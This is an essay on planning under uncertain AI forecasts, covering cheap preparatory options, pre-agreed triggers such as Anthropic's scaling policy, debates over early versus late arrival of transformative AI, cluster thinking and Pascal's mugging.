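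Forecasters who disagree about AI's future can sometimes agree on what to do. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of the *AI 2027* team describe the views they share with two researchers who expect AI to bring gradual gains, as earlier technologies did.

Policies that are worth adopting whether or not the forecast is right tend to be modest. Better unemployment insurance would help people through a few years of job losses, but it would do little about an AI system that its developers couldn't control. A government that adopts only such policies has not prepared for the cases where rapid change is most dangerous.

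### Cheap options

Planners can also spend a little now to be able to act quickly later. In January 2026 the British government set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit, with a panel of advisers from business and trade unions. Its job is to monitor AI's effects on the economy and advise on when new policies are needed (Markson, 2026, *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*). The government created the unit partly because the available evidence did not yet answer many of the questions that matter most for policy, according to its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026).

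A research unit makes sense under any of the forecasts, since it costs little compared with the policies it might recommend. *China's five-year plan targets AI's impact on jobs* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar step in China, whose employment plan for 2026–2030 orders the state to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys. A cheaper option is an exercise like the one-day event that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in spring 2025, where officials, academics and business people worked through possible AI futures (CIGI, *AI National Security Scenarios*).

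Monitoring doesn't protect anyone by itself. If the unit detects mass layoffs and the government then needs four years to design a response, the warning will prevent very little harm. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* stresses that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argues for building the capacity to regulate very advanced AI now, while its effects are still uncertain, so that institutions can respond to developments nobody foresaw.

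An option to slow AI down is more controversial. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP examined their case and concluded that some preparation is justified, although it found that progress towards automation is better understood than the risks or how much automation would accelerate AI. Building that capacity requires much weaker evidence than using it, as long as governments can be trusted not to use it too readily.

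### Pre-agreed triggers

A trigger is a commitment to take an expensive step if a stated sign appears. Suppose the step costs 20 and would avert half of a loss of 100, so it is worth taking only if the probability of the loss is above 40%. A planner who puts that probability at 20% shouldn't take the step now, because it would lose 10 on average (0.2 × 50 − 20).

Now suppose that a warning sign would appear in time in 90% of cases where rapid change is coming, and in 10% of cases where it isn't. If the sign appears, the probability rises from 20% to 69%, and the step is worth taking. The planner who waits for the sign can expect

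**0.2 × 0.9 × 50 − (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) × 20 = 3.8**

Even after subtracting 1 for staying ready, this beats both acting now and never acting. But the sign has to be informative. If it appeared in 60% of cases where change is coming and 30% of cases where it isn't, it would raise the probability only to 33%, which is below the threshold, so the trigger would be worthless.

The AI company Anthropic has used triggers of this kind since 2023. Its policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain abilities, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, or if the company could not establish that the model was sufficiently far below that level. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on these safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model needed them. The company could remove them later if the model proved to be below the threshold.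 Until then, it accepted that the safeguards' filters would occasionally block legitimate questions.

Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that its pre-set levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that it was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Passing the quick tests resembles the weak sign in the example, which appears too often when there is no danger.

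Anthropic also removed a trigger before having to act on it. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause development. Firstpost reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. A planner who relies on another organization's trigger should therefore allow for the chance that the organization will cancel it, particularly if following it would be burdensome.

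A law would be harder to cancel. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in summer 2026, which has not become law, would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. Companies would pay 2% of the value of the text units their models process or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise automatically once unemployment passed 5%. The increase would not require agreement on whether AI had become transformative, but an ordinary recession would also trigger it, and it would come only after people had lost their jobs.

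### Early arrival or late arrival?

People who work on AI's risks disagree about which possible arrival dates for transformative AI deserve most of their effort. Ord thinks they underrate projects that take five years or more. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 have since joined. Growth like that can make a slow project far more valuable than a quick one, if there is time for it. Ord adds that plans tailored to today's governments and companies may not work if transformative AI arrives late.

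Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees with many of Ord's points but thinks most people in the field should still focus on the possibility that transformative AI arrives early. Few people are prepared for that, planning is easier for a world that has changed little, and he considers early arrival more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. He also expects work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks the reverse is less often true. One commenter doubted that such work does so little harm, because AI companies use similar reasoning to justify pushing ahead. They argue that powerful AI may come soon, so careful people should be the ones building it.

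Part of this disagreement is about dates. The value of preparing for a period is the chance that AI arrives in it, multiplied by how much the work would help if it did. Ord gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years. Work on early arrival must therefore help four times as much as work on late arrival to be equally valuable. Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, so for him the two kinds of work are equally valuable if they help equally. (Full automation of AI research may come before Ord's milestone, so their views are closer than these numbers suggest.)

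Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated around 2035 than if that happened by the end of 2027. One reason is that a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. By this estimate, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

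Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well manage that. Donors probably can't, because it is difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, Forethought favours preparing for dates more than ten years away. These estimates depend on contestable judgements, such as how bad it would be for China to gain influence, but you don't need the exact figures to conclude that the answer varies with a person's skills and money.

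Ord also calculates how far to cut back on work that later events might make unnecessary. If the marginal value of work on a problem is inversely proportional to the total work done on it, *W*, and the work has a probability *q* of becoming unnecessary, then its expected marginal value is proportional to (1 − q) / W. The best division of work makes this value equal across equally important problems, so *W* should be proportional to 1 − q. Compared with a problem where the work will certainly matter, one where it has a 50% chance of becoming unnecessary should get half as much work, and one where it has a 90% chance should get a tenth. Ord concludes that this chance "isn't a filter", because even the 90% case deserves some work.

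The dispute matters less for everyone else. Ord thinks specialists may already be betting too heavily on early arrival, but he strongly recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to prepare for it. Greenblatt's argument supports the same conclusion.

### Limiting any single argument

The threshold formula multiplies several guesses, and one bad guess can determine the result. Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes an alternative. Someone using "sequence thinking" combines everything in a single chain of reasoning and accepts the result. Someone using "cluster thinking" considers the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar decisions, and limits how much any uncertain one can count.

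Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker cuts the estimated benefit of the space charity by 95% for speculation, 75% for doubts about its competence, 80% because experts prefer the other charity and 95% for the poor record of similar organisations. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity still ranks higher if the imagined benefit was large enough to start with. A cluster thinker would choose vaccination because almost every reliable perspective favours it.

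He gives several reasons to expect better decisions from cluster thinking. Long chains of reasoning often leave out a condition that would make the conclusion very unlikely. Good forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one outlier dominate. People also can't always correct for their own poor judgement. For example, a drunk person with an apparently excellent argument for jumping off a high place should stick to normal behaviour, because being drunk also impairs their ability to check the argument.

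This gives common sense a legitimate but limited role. Karnofsky notes that cluster thinking limits how much a speculative argument should influence someone's actions, without making its probability very low. A reader can leave the forecast at 20%, find no mistake in it, and still refuse to empty a pension fund because of it. To persuade that reader to act, a forecaster has to make the argument more reliable, for instance with a different kind of evidence, and not just show that nobody has refuted it.

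Using this method to ignore AI altogether would be a mistake. The panel's cautious forecast and Ord's both support a ten-year measure at a 5% threshold, so the case for cheap preparation doesn't rest on one chain of reasoning. Karnofsky also thought most people defer far too much to what seems normal, although he thought his own readers often deferred too little. He had at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including concerns about global catastrophic risks, because he underestimated how much research supported them. Seven years later he was arguing against waiting for a consensus on AI.

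### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If the possible loss is large enough, the threshold c / (a × L) falls almost to zero, and any claim seems to justify action. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns this problem into a dialogue, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises magical rewards in return. Pascal gives the promise a chance of one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days. The expected gain is

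**10^18 / 10^16 − 1 = 99 happy days**

and Pascal, who sees no flaw in the mathematics, hands over the wallet.

Critics of planning for AI sometimes suspect it of the same trick. The usual reply is that several per cent isn't a tiny probability. Even the panel's 3% for the next two years is about 300 trillion times Pascal's figure, and a loss of only 100 is enough to justify the measure in the worked case. The mugger can also raise the promised reward until the calculation favours him, whereas a planner has to estimate the loss before knowing the result.

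The reply is incomplete because the decision depends on the chance that an action makes a difference. In the worked case, a 5% chance of rapid change multiplied by a one-in-five chance of preventing the loss gives 1%, which is still far from Pascalian. But the chance that one person's donation or career changes the outcome might be one in a million or less. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* updates the dialogue for this case, with a mugger who relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it.

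Greenblatt answers that people act on small chances all the time, as when they vote, fight in wars or campaign for policies that might slightly reduce the risk of nuclear war. Few would call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the prize were large enough to justify the ticket price. This seems right for probabilities of that size, but it doesn't show where between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10 quadrillion a chance becomes too small to act on, and philosophers have no agreed answer. A planner can avoid the problem by checking whether a measure is still worthwhile when *L* includes only ordinary losses, such as jobs, savings and lives over the next few decades. If it is worthwhile only when *L* includes trillions of future people, it is reasonable to limit the weight given to that argument.

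### What false alarms cost

Acting at a 5% threshold means accepting many false alarms. If a planner takes twenty unrelated precautions, each against a 5% risk, about nineteen will turn out to be unnecessary. That doesn't show bad judgement if the precautions were cheap, but some false alarms do harm beyond the money spent on the precaution.

Credibility is the most obvious. If a false alarm costs an extra *k*, the worked example pays only when

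**p > (1 + k) / (20 + k)**

When *k* is 4, the threshold rises from 5% to 21%. Quiet preparation has a low *k*, so it can begin on weaker evidence than a public warning requires.

How forecasters phrase a warning also affects *k*. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. Lifland and colleagues' November update gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so even they leave at least a 35% chance that 2027 will end without it. If it does, people may dismiss the forecasters, and perhaps every later warning, even though the result would be only moderate evidence against them. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before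 2040. This is less memorable than a single year, but it wouldn't be discredited if 2027 ended without TED-AI.

Wasted effort is harder to see. One campaigner for a pause in AI development describes people who abandon promising projects because the full benefit might not come until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. They treat the median forecast date as a deadline after which nothing counts, although there is an even chance that transformative AI will arrive later. Frequent changes of plan can do more harm than a moderately wrong date, which is a reason to revise plans at fixed intervals rather than after every new model.

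### A prompt or a veto?

A sense of implausibility is most useful as a prompt to check each term in the threshold formula, because the feeling may be about any of them. A former civil servant might accept a 20% chance of rapid change but find it unbelievable that a new agency would avert a fifth of the damage. That doubt may come from watching many agencies fail, so it could deserve more trust than a feeling about AI. If the agency would avert only a fiftieth of the damage, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%, which is above the 20% chance the former civil servant accepts, so they are right to oppose the agency.

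Checking a forecast further is most useful when the result could change the decision. If a week of reading could leave someone's probability estimate anywhere between 10% and 30%, they can skip the reading before taking a measure that is justified above 5%, but they should do it before taking one that is justified only above 20%.

A sense that a forecast is unbelievable shouldn't rule out a cheap or easily reversed measure, because the feeling can't show that the probability is below the threshold for acting. It can justify delaying an expensive and irreversible measure while planners look for independent evidence, provided the delay would do little harm. If waiting would leave too little time to prepare, they should set a date for the decision and decide then on the evidence they have, even if the forecast still seems unbelievable.
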